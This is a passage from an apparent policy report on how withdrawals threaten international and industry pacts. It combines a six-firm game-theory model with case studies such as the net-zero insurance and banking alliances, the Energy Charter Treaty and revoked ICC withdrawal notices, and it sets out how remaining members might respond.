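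*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of climate negotiators, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer high membership minimums. One plausible reason is that they know a small country can't make up for the loss of a large one.

### When the others can't see an exit

In the chicken game, the firms can be sure of keeping the pact only if they know who has already left. Suppose *k* is 5 and all six must decide on the same day whether to send a notice they can't revoke. A firm that leaves alone earns 15, but if two leave, the pact lapses and everyone earns nothing. If all six reason alike, the only equilibrium is for each to leave with probability 7/32, or about 22 per cent, which makes leaving and staying worth the same on average. Two or more firms then leave 39 per cent of the time, ending a pact they would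 all have preferred to keep.

Publishing each notice immediately and letting firms revoke it removes most of this risk. The firm that gave notice later would see that its exit would end the pact and could withdraw its notice.

A firm can also stop complying without giving notice. If a pact has five members and lapses when any of them leaves, a firm that secretly stops complying earns 12 a year instead of 5 until the others find out, and nothing afterward. This is profitable if detection takes more than five twelfths of the time left, which is 25 months at the start of a five-year pact. Reviews as slow as the Paris Agreement's would not deter it, but monthly reports that revealed the breach would deter it until the last few months of the pact.

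Detection helps only if the others can then respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares international AI agreements and finds that a side gains less by defecting first when the other can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects a breach. If an agreement relies on restrictions built into AI chips, one side may secretly develop ways around them. The other side then needs time to disable the restrictions on its own chips, and the defector's lead grows in the meantime. In the six-firm model, this delay has the same effect as slower detection, so a drafter should add it to the detection time.

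Hidden exits are easier to spot when there are few signatories. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) makes this point about AI laboratories, but adds that verifying each deal still has a cost.

### When the same signatories decide every year

Repeating the decision to contribute every year seems at first to solve the problem without a lapse clause. Suppose the six firms agree that if anyone leaves, all of them will stop contributing forever. A firm that leaves then earns 15 in the first year and nothing afterwards, instead of 8 every year. It will stay if it values money earned next year at 47 per cent or more of the same amount earned this year, as most firms would.

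This threat has the same weakness as a strict lapse rule. After the exit, the other five would each earn 5 a year by carrying on, and punishing the one firm would mean giving that up forever. In a 1998 paper, Barrett looks for a punishment that the group would actually carry out. He uses a strategy called Getting-Even, in which a firm that stopped contributing for a year has to contribute for a year while the others don't. Full cooperation then resumes.

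During that year the punishers each receive 3 from the returning firm's work. If they forgave it at once, all six firms would contribute and each would earn 8, so they would rather forgive. With only four firms, full cooperation earns each of them 2, less than the 3 from punishing, so they are willing to punish. The largest group that can sustain full cooperation this way is (*b* + *c*)/*b*, or 13/3, rounded down, which is again four. Repetition therefore does not enlarge the stable pact in this example. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similarly pessimistic result for resources that many countries share, using both a single-round and a repeated model.

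A fixed end date makes matters worse because members have no later earnings to lose in the final year, so threats of future losses no longer deter them. If everyone expects the others to stop contributing in the final year, the threat also fails in the year before, and so on back to the start. An automatic lapse avoids this because it takes away the leaver's benefit in the same year, provided the others detect the exit at once and don't form a replacement.

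The payoffs may also change from year to year. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two AI firms that choose how fast to advance and risk disaster if they pass a safety threshold. In the model, risk rises with distance above the threshold, but never at an increasing rate. When the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold and both race if they are further above it. A pact calculated to be stable this year may therefore be unstable later, even if its members and rules stay the same.

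Benefits that only members receive can counteract this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause between two countries that also commits the one behind to match the leader's safety research while both comply. In its simulations of a 36-month pause, the research term lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Cooperation also lasts longer because it is worth more to both countries. In the six-firm model, a firm that lost a benefit of 3 a year by leaving would gain 4 instead of 7, and one that lost a benefit of 7 would gain nothing.

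### Estimating the minimums

To use the cascade model, an assessor needs an estimate of every member's minimum, not just the average. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot when the spread (the standard deviation) is just under 12.2, but nearly all of them do when it is just over 12.2.

Small errors can matter just as much in a pact. If the six firms' estimated minimums of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 are right, the exit of a firm with a minimum of 2 empties the pact. But suppose the estimates of 5, 4 and 3 each have an independent one in five chance of being one too high. If any of them is too high, the cascade stops with at least two members left. The pact empties only if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51 per cent.

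Members also have reasons to mislead an assessor. A firm may overstate its minimum to make its threat to leave more credible and win concessions, or understate it to reassure investors. An assessor can more easily check the firm's exposure to rivals outside the commitment and what it would lose by leaving, at least when those losses are deposits, contracts and members-only benefits.

An assessor can then raise and lower each estimate by one, rerunning the cascade after each change. If no single change alters the result, the forecast is fairly robust. If one does, as with the firm whose minimum was either 5 or 4, that firm is worth investigating, and perhaps offering better terms, before anyone gives notice.

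## Checking the prediction against pacts that lost members

In the cascade model, each firm leaves because too few others remain. Real signatories can also leave one after another because they all face the same outside pressure, and the exit dates look much the same in both cases. If outside pressure is the cause, the members most exposed to it should leave and the rest should stay. If members are reacting to one another, members with little exposure should leave too, and late leavers may cite the earlier exits as their reason.

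### The insurers' alliance, 2023

Eight European insurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021. Members promised to bring the emissions of the businesses they insure to net zero by 2050. They could leave just by announcing it.

The alliance had 30 members in March 2023. At the end of that month Munich Re, one of the founders, left and cited "material antitrust risks", meaning that courts might treat a joint climate policy among competitors as illegal collusion. Zurich and Hannover Re followed in April, as JD Supra reported. Two other important members said they were "monitoring" developments, according to Commercial Risk's *NZIA members ‘monitoring’ developments as third insurer departs*.

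On 15 May the attorneys general of 23 Republican-run American states wrote to the alliance's members, questioning whether their commitments were legal. Swiss Re left a week later. AXA, SCOR and Allianz left on 25 May. AXA had chaired the alliance, as Marsh (2023) noted in *ESG-Bashing Triggers More Defections From Insurer Climate Group*. By then six of the eight founders had left. Wilkes (2023), in *Breakup of Insurers’ Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears*, counted 12 departures from a membership of 28 between the letter and 2 June. By 7 June 14 members remained, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

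The alliance lost three members in about seven weeks before the letter, or one every 16 days, and then one every day and a half after it. That jump is hard to explain by imitation alone, since nothing about Hannover Re's exit in April would make a dozen insurers leave in late May.

The leavers' exposure to the United States supports the same conclusion. The UN Environment Programme, which convened the alliance, said that the insurers leaving were "particularly those with significant US business and exposure" (ESG Today, *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*). No American insurer had ever joined, but many of the European leavers earned a large part of their premiums in the United States. Each state there has its own insurance regulator, so an insurer that angered 23 states risked trouble in all of those markets.

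Imitation may still have added to the speed. Each exit left fewer companies to share the attorneys general's attention and the legal costs, so staying became riskier for those who remained. In the cascade model, the letter raised the minimum membership each company needed to stay, and the first exits then took membership below many of those minimums. With 12 departures in 18 days, nobody can measure the letter's effect separately from that of imitation.

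In July 2023, the alliance dropped its requirement to set emission targets, but it did not recover. The UN Environment Programme replaced it with a discussion forum in April 2024.

### The banking alliance, 2024 to 2025

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, also founded in 2021, was much larger. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, which together held more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

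Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had followed by 7 January 2025. Canada's six largest banks left later that month, followed by several Japanese banks in the spring, HSBC in July, and Barclays and UBS in August.

Antitrust pressure explains much of this. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* attributes the first exits to fear of antitrust lawsuits. But 19 state attorneys general had already demanded documents about the alliance from the same six American banks in October 2022, and all six stayed for two more years. Unlike insurers, banks answer mainly to federal regulators. That may be why state officials could break up the insurers' alliance in 2023, while the banks waited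 until a new federal administration was about to take office.

The evidence that later leavers reacted to earlier ones is better for the banks than for the insurers. Barclays said it left because most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. HSBC, Barclays and UBS all have large American businesses, so they had faced the same pressure in December, but they stayed for another seven or eight months. Pressure started the exits, and by the summer the earlier exits had become a reason to leave.

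The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it issued more flexible guidance on climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), and it no longer required members to align their lending with 1.5°C of warming. Three of the largest remaining banks left anyway. One likely reason is that the legal risk came from belonging to a group of competitors, whatever its target. Most of the American banks that left kept their own net-zero goals for a while. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* found that Wells Fargo had abandoned its goals and the other five had kept theirs, although Sierra Club considers those goals too weak.

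In August 2025 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance paused its work and asked its members to vote on replacing it with guidelines that have no membership. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). No rule required the remaining banks to close it, but they chose to do so ten months after the first American exit.

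The outcome was different for a sister group of asset managers. BlackRock, the largest asset manager in the world, left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities shortly afterwards (ESG Dive, 2025). In October it announced much weaker terms, under which members no longer have to aim for net-zero portfolios by 2050 (Bloomberg Law, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025). The suspension was somewhat like the dormant phase of the popular vote compact, because it gave members time to renegotiate without having to defend the old commitment.

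### Five exits from the landmine convention

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, needed 40 ratifications to take effect and has no reversion rule. A party may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

No state left the convention for a quarter of a century. Then, on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. The convention had 164 parties at the time, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The three Baltic states gave notice in late June. Ichikawa confirmed in *Statement by the 22MSP President* (2025) that these were the first withdrawals in the convention's history.

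| Country | Withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 |

The dates for Finland and Poland come from the mine-clearance charity MAG. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that more countries have left the treaty than have left any other humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The exits clearly had a shared cause. All five countries border Russia or its exclave Kaliningrad, Russia never joined the convention, and all five gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes how even Canada, one of the convention's main champions, blamed Russia when it expressed regret at the exits. Exposure to Russia made a country more likely to leave but didn't determine whether it would, since Norway also borders Russia and announced that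 it would stay.

Four of the countries planned their exit together, so this was not really a chain in which each departure prompted the next. A joint exit resembles an assurance contract in reverse. A government that fears being the only one to abandon a ban on landmines can wait until its neighbours are ready to leave too, and the four governments then share the criticism. A forecast that treats signatories as separate decision-makers will miss the possibility that allies leave as a block.

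The five exits removed around 3 per cent of the membership and left about 160 parties, far too many to trigger a rule ending the convention below 40. They also changed very little about what the remaining parties gain from the ban, since most of those parties have no Russian border to defend.

The wartime clause was also tested in 2025, when Ukraine decided that it wanted to leave the convention. The clause prevents a country at war from completing a withdrawal, so Ukraine instead declared its obligations suspended, which the convention does not provide for. Barring exit when a party most wanted it therefore led to a disputed form of non-compliance.

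### The Energy Charter Treaty

Of these cases, the Energy Charter Treaty is the most like a threshold-triggered commitment that is slowly losing members. It took effect in April 1998, after 30 ratifications. It protects foreign investments in energy, including fossil fuels, and lets investors sue governments before international arbitrators. A party that has belonged for five years may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect a year later.

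Italy left on its own at the start of 2016, and no other party gave notice for almost seven years. In 2022 the parties negotiated a reform that several European governments thought too weak. Van Bael & Bellis (2022) reported that Spain, the Netherlands, France and Poland intended to leave because they considered the treaty incompatible with the Paris Agreement. Linklaters' *The protection of investments in the energy sector* lists Belgium, Germany, Slovenia and Luxembourg as the next to announce that they would leave, and calls the sequence a cascade.

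Formal notices came much more slowly than announcements. Most of the dates below come from *The Energy Charter Treaty* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The dates for Lithuania and for the 2026 notices come from the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2025) and *All News*.

| Year of notice | Parties giving notice |
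|---|---|
| 2014 | Italy |
| 2022 | France, Germany, Poland |
| 2023 | Luxembourg, Slovenia |
| 2024 | Portugal, Spain, United Kingdom, Netherlands, European Union, Euratom, Denmark |
| 2025 | Lithuania |
| 2026 | Iceland, Ireland, Romania, Bulgaria, Moldova, Sweden |

Spain gave notice of withdrawal about a year and a half after announcing that it would leave. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *The Energy Charter Treaty* still listed Belgium among the 40 parties in March 2026. The exits have taken four years and are still going on, although anyone counting announcements in late 2022 would have expected a collapse within a year or so.

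Shared dissatisfaction explains the first wave of exits. After 2024 the exits themselves probably mattered more, because the European Union, which had negotiated the reform on its members' behalf, was one of the parties that left. An EU country that stays now belongs to an energy treaty that the Union has left, as have most of the large European economies it once covered. Eight more parties have given notice since the Union did, including Iceland and Moldova, which aren't EU members but have close ties to it. The evidence for a pure chain reaction is still weak, since the original objection to the treaty applies to the later leavers too. Slovakia and Croatia, both EU members, ratified the reformed treaty in 2026.

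Lithuania's exit in August 2026 reduced the number of parties from 40 to 39, and the six withdrawal notices given in 2026 will leave 33 by October 2027 if nobody revokes one or joins. The treaty will continue because it has no reversion rule. If its drafters had made it lapse when membership fell below 30, the number needed to activate it, only three of the 33 could leave without ending it. Twelve of the 33 are EU members, so under that rule any four of them could end the treaty for everyone, including Japan and the countries of Central Asia.

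The treaty also has the strongest rule on accrued obligations of any case here. Investments that exist when a withdrawal takes effect remain protected for 20 more years, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty*. The British oil company Rockhopper used this rule to sue Italy in 2017, after Italy had left. Arbitrators awarded it about €190 million in 2022, but a second panel annulled the award in 2025.

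Fourteen parties have left even though such a clause keeps them exposed to lawsuits for two decades. This is partly because the 20 years start on the day the exit takes effect, so staying only postpones the end of the exposure. Italy's exposure ends in 2036 and Lithuania's in 2046. New investments also gain protection for as long as a country remains a member. A government that is sure it will leave eventually should therefore leave soon. A drafter who wants a survival clause to deter exit should make the burden heavier for parties that leave earlier. A deposit returned in yearly instalments does this, because a party that leaves early forfeits more of it.

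EU governments also weakened the clause. In June 2024, almost all of them declared that investors from one EU country could not bring arbitration claims under the treaty against another EU country. Members that leave a pact together can agree to waive the obligations they would otherwise have to one another.

### How often one exit leads to more

These cases are famous because so many members left, so they may not be typical. Finding out what usually happens after a member leaves requires a list of exits compiled without regard to what followed.

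The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have compiled a record of withdrawals from international organisations, which they define as treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They searched a news database, archives and other records for exits from 534 organisations. Their policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or between three and four a year worldwide. About half of the states that left came back. By some calculations, governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave.

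One member's exit does not usually prompt others to leave. Most exits are isolated, and many apparent clusters consist of one country leaving several organisations, as Canada did after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. Other clusters result from upheavals such as the start of the Cold War, or from a decision that several members dislike. Several whaling states left the International Whaling Commission after it agreed in 1982 to ban commercial whaling, but the commission survived.

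The exception is when a powerful state leaves, which makes further exits more likely. The brief's example is the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). After the United Kingdom left in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017. But seven of them were also European Union members during years of budget cuts, so a shared wish to save money could explain some of those exits.

UNIDO had already lost a bigger member, the United States, which announced its exit in 1995 and took a quarter of the budget with it. The organisation cut staff and restructured. Those reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. Eight countries imitated the later exit of a smaller member, so the leaver's size cannot fully explain whether others follow.

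An exit can also discourage others from leaving. *Brexit Domino?* (Walter 2021) studies how voters use another country's experience to judge whether leaving is feasible and desirable. Britain's difficult departure from the European Union seems to have made leaving less attractive to voters in the remaining member states.

### How often an exit is fatal

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, tested whether exits shorten an organisation's life. They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, and used a survival model. Such a model estimates how each factor changes the chance that an organisation dies in a given year, provided it has lasted until then. Theirs controls for region, purpose, size and the two world wars.

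Only about 13 per cent of withdrawals were from organisations that later died, and only 7 per cent of deaths followed a withdrawal. The table converts the model's main estimates for the year after an exit is announced into multiples of the ordinary risk of death.

| Kind of exit | Estimated risk of death | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 times |
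| Each additional member that leaves | 1.3 times | 0.7 to 2.5 times |
| A founding member | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 times |

The first two results are not statistically significant, and their intervals are compatible with both no effect and an exit that triples the risk. The researchers take these results as support for their view that ordinary exits are harmless, but the intervals are too wide for that much confidence. An earlier draft of the same study, Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that having several members leave raised the risk of death.

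The founder result is firmer, but it may not be causal. Some founders leave because the organisation has already lost its purpose. The founding members of the Warsaw Pact left as the Cold War ended, and the end of the Cold War would have finished the alliance anyway.

The study finds that an organisation is safer after an economically powerful member leaves, but this probably reflects an absence of quick deaths rather than a benefit from losing the member. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, 44 survived and five died (the article gives no outcome for the other two). The estimated coefficient is −37, which would mean that the risk of death falls practically to zero. Survival models tend to produce such extreme estimates when no case in the data died in the period being measured, which here is the year after the exit.

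Three of the five pacts that collapsed were commodity organisations. One was the International Bauxite Association. Australia, which mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave. Other key members also left, money ran short, and the association dissolved. The model with one large firm predicts this, because an agreement among producers is worth little once the largest of them sells freely.

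### What the record leaves out

The alliances of insurers and banks are weak evidence about company pacts in general. They are well known because they collapsed, whereas a company that leaves an industry code without consequence gets a short news item at most. They also belonged to the same UN-backed group and faced the same opponents, so they are closer to one observation than two.

The list of 387 withdrawals has a smaller problem of this kind, because journalists are less likely to report a quiet exit from an obscure body than a dramatic one. Including the missing exits would probably make contagion look even rarer.

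The survival study's data is also a poor guide to a small pact. The study excludes two small bodies because withdrawal and death were the same event there. It counts an organisation as dead when it has fewer than three members, so a group of three cannot survive a single exit. The exclusion is sensible for testing whether exits cause deaths in general, but a pact of five or six companies resembles the excluded bodies more than it resembles a UN agency with 170 members.

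Most international organisations also give their members things outsiders don't get, such as votes, loans or technical help. This makes free riding less tempting than under a pledge of restraint, where outsiders enjoy much of the benefit. A withdrawal from such a pledge is therefore probably more likely to prompt others than a withdrawal from an organisation, which rarely does.

### Experiments with groups that can refuse to form

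Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers report every group, including those where nothing notable happened. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put people in groups of four. In each round, players first chose whether to join an institution that would make its members contribute in full. The institution took effect only if everyone who had joined then voted for it. Anyone who stayed out was free to contribute nothing.

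In one version, each of the four players received 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. Suppose each player starts with 20 tokens, and leave aside the cost of running the institution.

| Players in the institution | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

A player who expects the other three to go ahead earns more by staying out (44) than by joining (32). The three should go ahead if they care only about their own earnings, because each earns 24 with the institution and 20 without it. In the experiment, however, players rejected most institutions that left someone outside, and most of those they put into effect included all four players. Contributions were higher than in groups that could not form an institution.

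The players did stop, though the IPCC review doubted that a pact's remaining members would. They gave up 4 tokens each so that nobody could free ride on them. If company boards feel the same resentment, a strict lapse rule will deter more exits than the six-firm model predicts.

McEvoy, Murphy, Spraggon and Stranlund (2011), in *The problem of maintaining compliance within stable coalitions*, studied coalitions whose members could break their promise after joining and had to pay for an outside enforcer. Theory predicted that these coalitions would be larger and provide more of the public good than coalitions with automatic compliance, but they provided less, partly because many members cheated. Average provision rose significantly when the rules required everyone to join before a coalition could form.

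Both experiments therefore favour strict minimums, but their conditions suited such minimums. Players could not go bankrupt, merge with a rival or receive a letter from 23 attorneys general, so neither experiment tested the accidental exits that make requiring everyone to take part risky. A group that failed to form could also try again in the next round, a few minutes later.

### Comparing the cases

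The table adds Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol, the American exits from the Paris Agreement and the end of the Washington Naval Treaty. Membership figures are for the time of the first exit shown, and some are approximate.

| Pact | Members | First to leave | Reversion rule | Shared outside pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' alliance, 2023 | 30 | Munich Re, a large founder | None | Strong: US states | 16 left in ten weeks; closed within 13 months |
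| Banking alliance, 2024 | Nearly 150 | Goldman Sachs, then five more large US banks | None | Strong: US politics and antitrust | Most of the largest banks left; closed in ten months |
| Asset managers' initiative, 2025 | Over 300 | BlackRock, the largest | None | Strong: US politics and antitrust | Suspended, then resumed on weaker terms |
| Ottawa Convention, 2025 | About 165 | Three small states together | None | Strong, but only near Russia | Five left; convention continues |
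| Energy Charter Treaty, 2022 | Just over 50 | France, Germany and Poland | None | Strong within the EU | 13 left and six are leaving; treaty continues |
| UNIDO, 1995 | About 170 | United States, a quarter of the budget | None | Weak | Reformed; Britain and Germany stayed |
| UNIDO, 2012 | About 170 | United Kingdom | None | Moderate: budget cuts | Eight followed in five years; organisation continues |
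| Kyoto Protocol, 2011 | Over 190 | Canada, 3.3% of counted emissions | None | Moderate: cost of new targets | No other withdrawals; several members took no new target |
| Paris Agreement, 2019 and 2025 | Over 185 | United States, 17.9% of counted emissions | None | Weak | No other withdrawals |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1934 | 5 | Japan, a major naval power | One exit ends it | Weak | Ended for all five |

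Shared outside pressure is more closely associated with runs of exits than any other feature in the table. Every pact that lost a large part of its membership was under such pressure. Where only some members faced it, as near Russia, the exits were roughly limited to those members. The size of the first leaver is a poor guide to whether others will follow. Few followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement or UNIDO, while three small Baltic states were the first of five to leave their pact.

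Members seem to leave faster when exit is easier. The insurers and banks could leave simply by announcing it, and their alliances collapsed within months. Parties to the Energy Charter Treaty, under comparable pressure from their own voters and courts, have to give a year's notice and have been leaving for four years. Governments are also slower than companies, so the notice period doesn't explain all of the difference.

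The table offers almost no evidence on reversion rules. Only the Washington treaty had one, and it did not stop Japan from leaving, because Japan wanted the limits to end. No case shows what a member does when it wants to free ride but knows that its exit would end the pact. The six-firm model's central prediction, that pivotal members stay, therefore rests on theory and laboratory experiments with students.

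The cases suggest that an assessor should measure slack by the membership that would remain if the largest group sharing a regulator, a government or a neighbour left. The insurers' alliance still had 29 members after its first exit in March 2023, so it would have looked safe to an assessor who subtracted one likely leaver at a time. Subtracting every member with a large American business would have shown how few might remain.

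## Responding when a signatory gives notice

Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice without the other parties' consent until its exit takes effect. *Gambia and South Africa to remain in the International Criminal Court*, by the human rights federation FIDH, adds that a state that revokes in time does not have to ratify the treaty again.

Companies don't have the right to revoke a notice of withdrawal by default. In English law, for example, a party that gives notice to end a contract generally can't take it back unless the other side agrees. A company pact should therefore state whether a signatory may revoke its notice, and until when.

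### Four notices that governments took back

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications to take effect and lets members leave on a year's notice. South Africa, The Gambia and Hungary all gave notice and then revoked it. The United States also revoked its notice to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail.

| | Notice received | Exit due | Notice revoked | What changed |
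|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19 October 2016 | 19 October 2017 | 7 March 2017 | Court ruling |
| The Gambia | 10 November 2016 | 10 November 2017 | 10 February 2017 | New president |
| United States (postal union) | 17 October 2018 | 17 October 2019 | 10 October 2019 | New postal rates |
| Hungary | 2 June 2025 | 2 June 2026 | 29 May 2026 | New government |

South Africa gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) after a dispute over its refusal to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, according to *South Africa revokes decision to leave ICC*. In February 2017 a South African court ruled that the government should have obtained parliament's approval first. The government then revoked its notice, and its letter in the United Nations' *Withdrawal of Notification of Withdrawal* (2017) says only that it did so to comply with the judgment. The BBC's *South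 Africa revokes ICC withdrawal after court ruling* warned that the government might try again, but South Africa has remained a member.

The Gambia reversed its decision to leave the International Criminal Court after electing a new president, according to the Assembly of States Parties, which represents the Court's members. Hungary also changed government, and its new parliament voted 133 to 37 to stay, according to DT Next's *Hungary's parliament votes to remain member of International Criminal Court*. The United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) records the revocation of Hungary's notice four days before the exit was due.

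Domestic courts and voters brought about the three Court reversals, and the year's notice gave them time to do it. Concessions from the other members don't explain any of the three. The remaining signatories can help by checking whether the leaver followed its own rules. A drafter can require every notice to include proof that the legislature or, for a company, the board approved it.

Two of the four governments revoked their notices in the last week before exit, which leaves other members little time to plan. An earlier deadline for revoking would help them but could shut out a member that wants to stay. A deadline one month before Hungary's exit would have passed on 2 May 2026, almost four weeks before it revoked its notice. Article 68 also sets no limit on repeated notices, so a state could give notice every year and revoke it every time. A pact can discourage this by starting a new minimum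 stay whenever a signatory revokes.

### What to establish before choosing a response

The remaining signatories should first find out whether the leaver stopped complying before it gave notice. The International Criminal Court wants Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for alleged war crimes, but Hungary didn't arrest him when he visited from 3 to 6 April 2025. It gave notice two months later. On 24 July the judges found that Hungary had breached its obligations and would remain bound by them until 2 June 2026, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Referral by the Presidency of the International Criminal Court of Hungary’s Non-Compliance* (2025). They could rule within four months of the visit because it was public, but a hidden breach would take longer to establish.

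If the departing signatory has stopped complying, the others should object quickly. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows about a breach but acts as though it accepts it can lose the right to suspend or terminate the treaty on that ground. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty because of a breach must normally give the other parties three months to object, which is a quarter of a one-year notice period.

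Next, they should recount the membership against the reversion rule. They should count only members with a current obligation on the day the exit takes effect, leaving out anyone else who has given notice. The Court had 125 members when Hungary gave notice, and its treaty has no reversion rule. Even if a rule had ended the treaty below 60 members, another 65 would have had to follow Hungary, so the others had no need to make concessions to save it. In the six-firm pact that lapses below five members, by contrast, once one firm has given notice, every remaining firm is pivotal because the pact would lapse if any of them also left.

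Each remaining signatory should then say publicly whether it will stay. After Hungary gave notice, the president of the Assembly of States Parties declared that its 125 countries were "deeply dedicated" to the Court's mission, but a statement on everyone's behalf can't show which members are wavering. In October 2026, after the United States announced sanctions against the Court, eight members issued a joint statement of support, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026). They were the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands.

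This is better evidence, because each government put its own name to it, but eight governments are a small share of the membership. Human Rights Watch's *Italy, Hungary’s Snub of ICC Arrests Should Be a Wake-Up Call* (2026) recounts that in January 2025 Italy had also arrested a Libyan suspect wanted by the Court, then released him and sent him home. An assessor should therefore give more weight to a member's recent conduct than to its statement.

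Publicly asking the remaining signatories to recommit can backfire, since every refusal gives the others a reason to leave. An organiser can instead collect their statements privately and publish them once enough members have signed. This is an assurance contract for staying, and it protects a signatory from being the only one to recommit.

The members have to finish these checks early enough to act on the results. In the earlier example with twelve weeks' notice, they would have to finish within the first two weeks.

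### When to bargain

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe withdrawal as often a last attempt to negotiate after a country has failed to change an organisation from within. Countries are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from the other members' and their power is declining. A declining country has a reason to press its demands now, because it expects to have less influence later.

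The postal union shows how members can use a notice period to reach a deal. The United States complained that it received too little for delivering small packets from countries such as China. It said in its notice that it would stay if the members fixed the rates, according to the UPU. By June 2019, 128 of the 192 members, exactly two thirds, had voted by post for a special congress. The congress met in September and agreed to raise the rates faster, and the United States revoked its notice by letter on 10 October, according to the UPU's *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from Postal Union* (2019). The demand was specific, and the members could meet it without giving up the union's purpose.

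Concessions are riskier when they weaken the agreement's purpose. In 1959 several members of the International Whaling Commission threatened to leave over catch limits. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan dropped their threats, but the Netherlands left anyway. It returned in 1962 after further changes, left again in 1970 and came back in 1977. In its effort to keep its members together, the commission set no overall catch limit for the Antarctic for two seasons in the early 1960s, which left whales there less protected.

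A concession can also invite new demands. After President Trump threatened in 2018 to leave NATO, the other allies moved faster towards spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence. Under renewed American pressure in 2025, they agreed to aim for 5 per cent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave them a strong reason to spend more, so the American threats explain only part of the increase.

Suppose the pact in the six-firm model has no reversion rule, so any firm gains 7 a year by leaving. When one firm threatens to leave, the others can keep it in by paying it 7 a year, split equally among them. Then a second firm and a third make the same threat.

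| Firms being paid to stay | Each paying firm's cost | Each paying firm's earnings | Its earnings if the latest firm left instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8 | – |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 14 | −6 | −5.5 |

Each of the first three payments is better for the paying firms than losing another member. Yet by the third, their earnings have fallen from 8 to 1, while every firm that made a threat earns 15. Members judging a concession therefore have to consider how many others could make the same demand, as well as what they would lose if one signatory left.

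They can reduce this risk by changing the rules for everyone, as the postal union did, so that a member gains no special benefit from threatening to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regular reviews in which all members raise their complaints together, instead of separate responses to each complaint. If a review is due next year, members can refuse to negotiate under the pressure of a notice and still consider changes at the review.

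### When to hold firm or release everyone

Refusing a departing member's demands makes sense if leaving would hurt that member. If the six-firm pact lapses when it has fewer than six members, for example, a firm that leaves loses 8 a year. Refusing doesn't work against a member that wants the pledge to end, as Japan did in 1934.

It can also make sense to let an unwilling member go. NPWJ (2026), a group that campaigns for international justice, welcomed Hungary's decision to leave the Court. It argued that a state that won't arrest fugitives shouldn't enjoy the privileges of membership, and that the Court would take Hungary back when it was ready. A reluctant member's departure may also help the rest agree. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, four months after the United States gave notice, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that the members could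 have agreed on such a treaty if the United States had still been taking part in the negotiations. Nobody can test that, and the treaty covers fewer countries without the United States.

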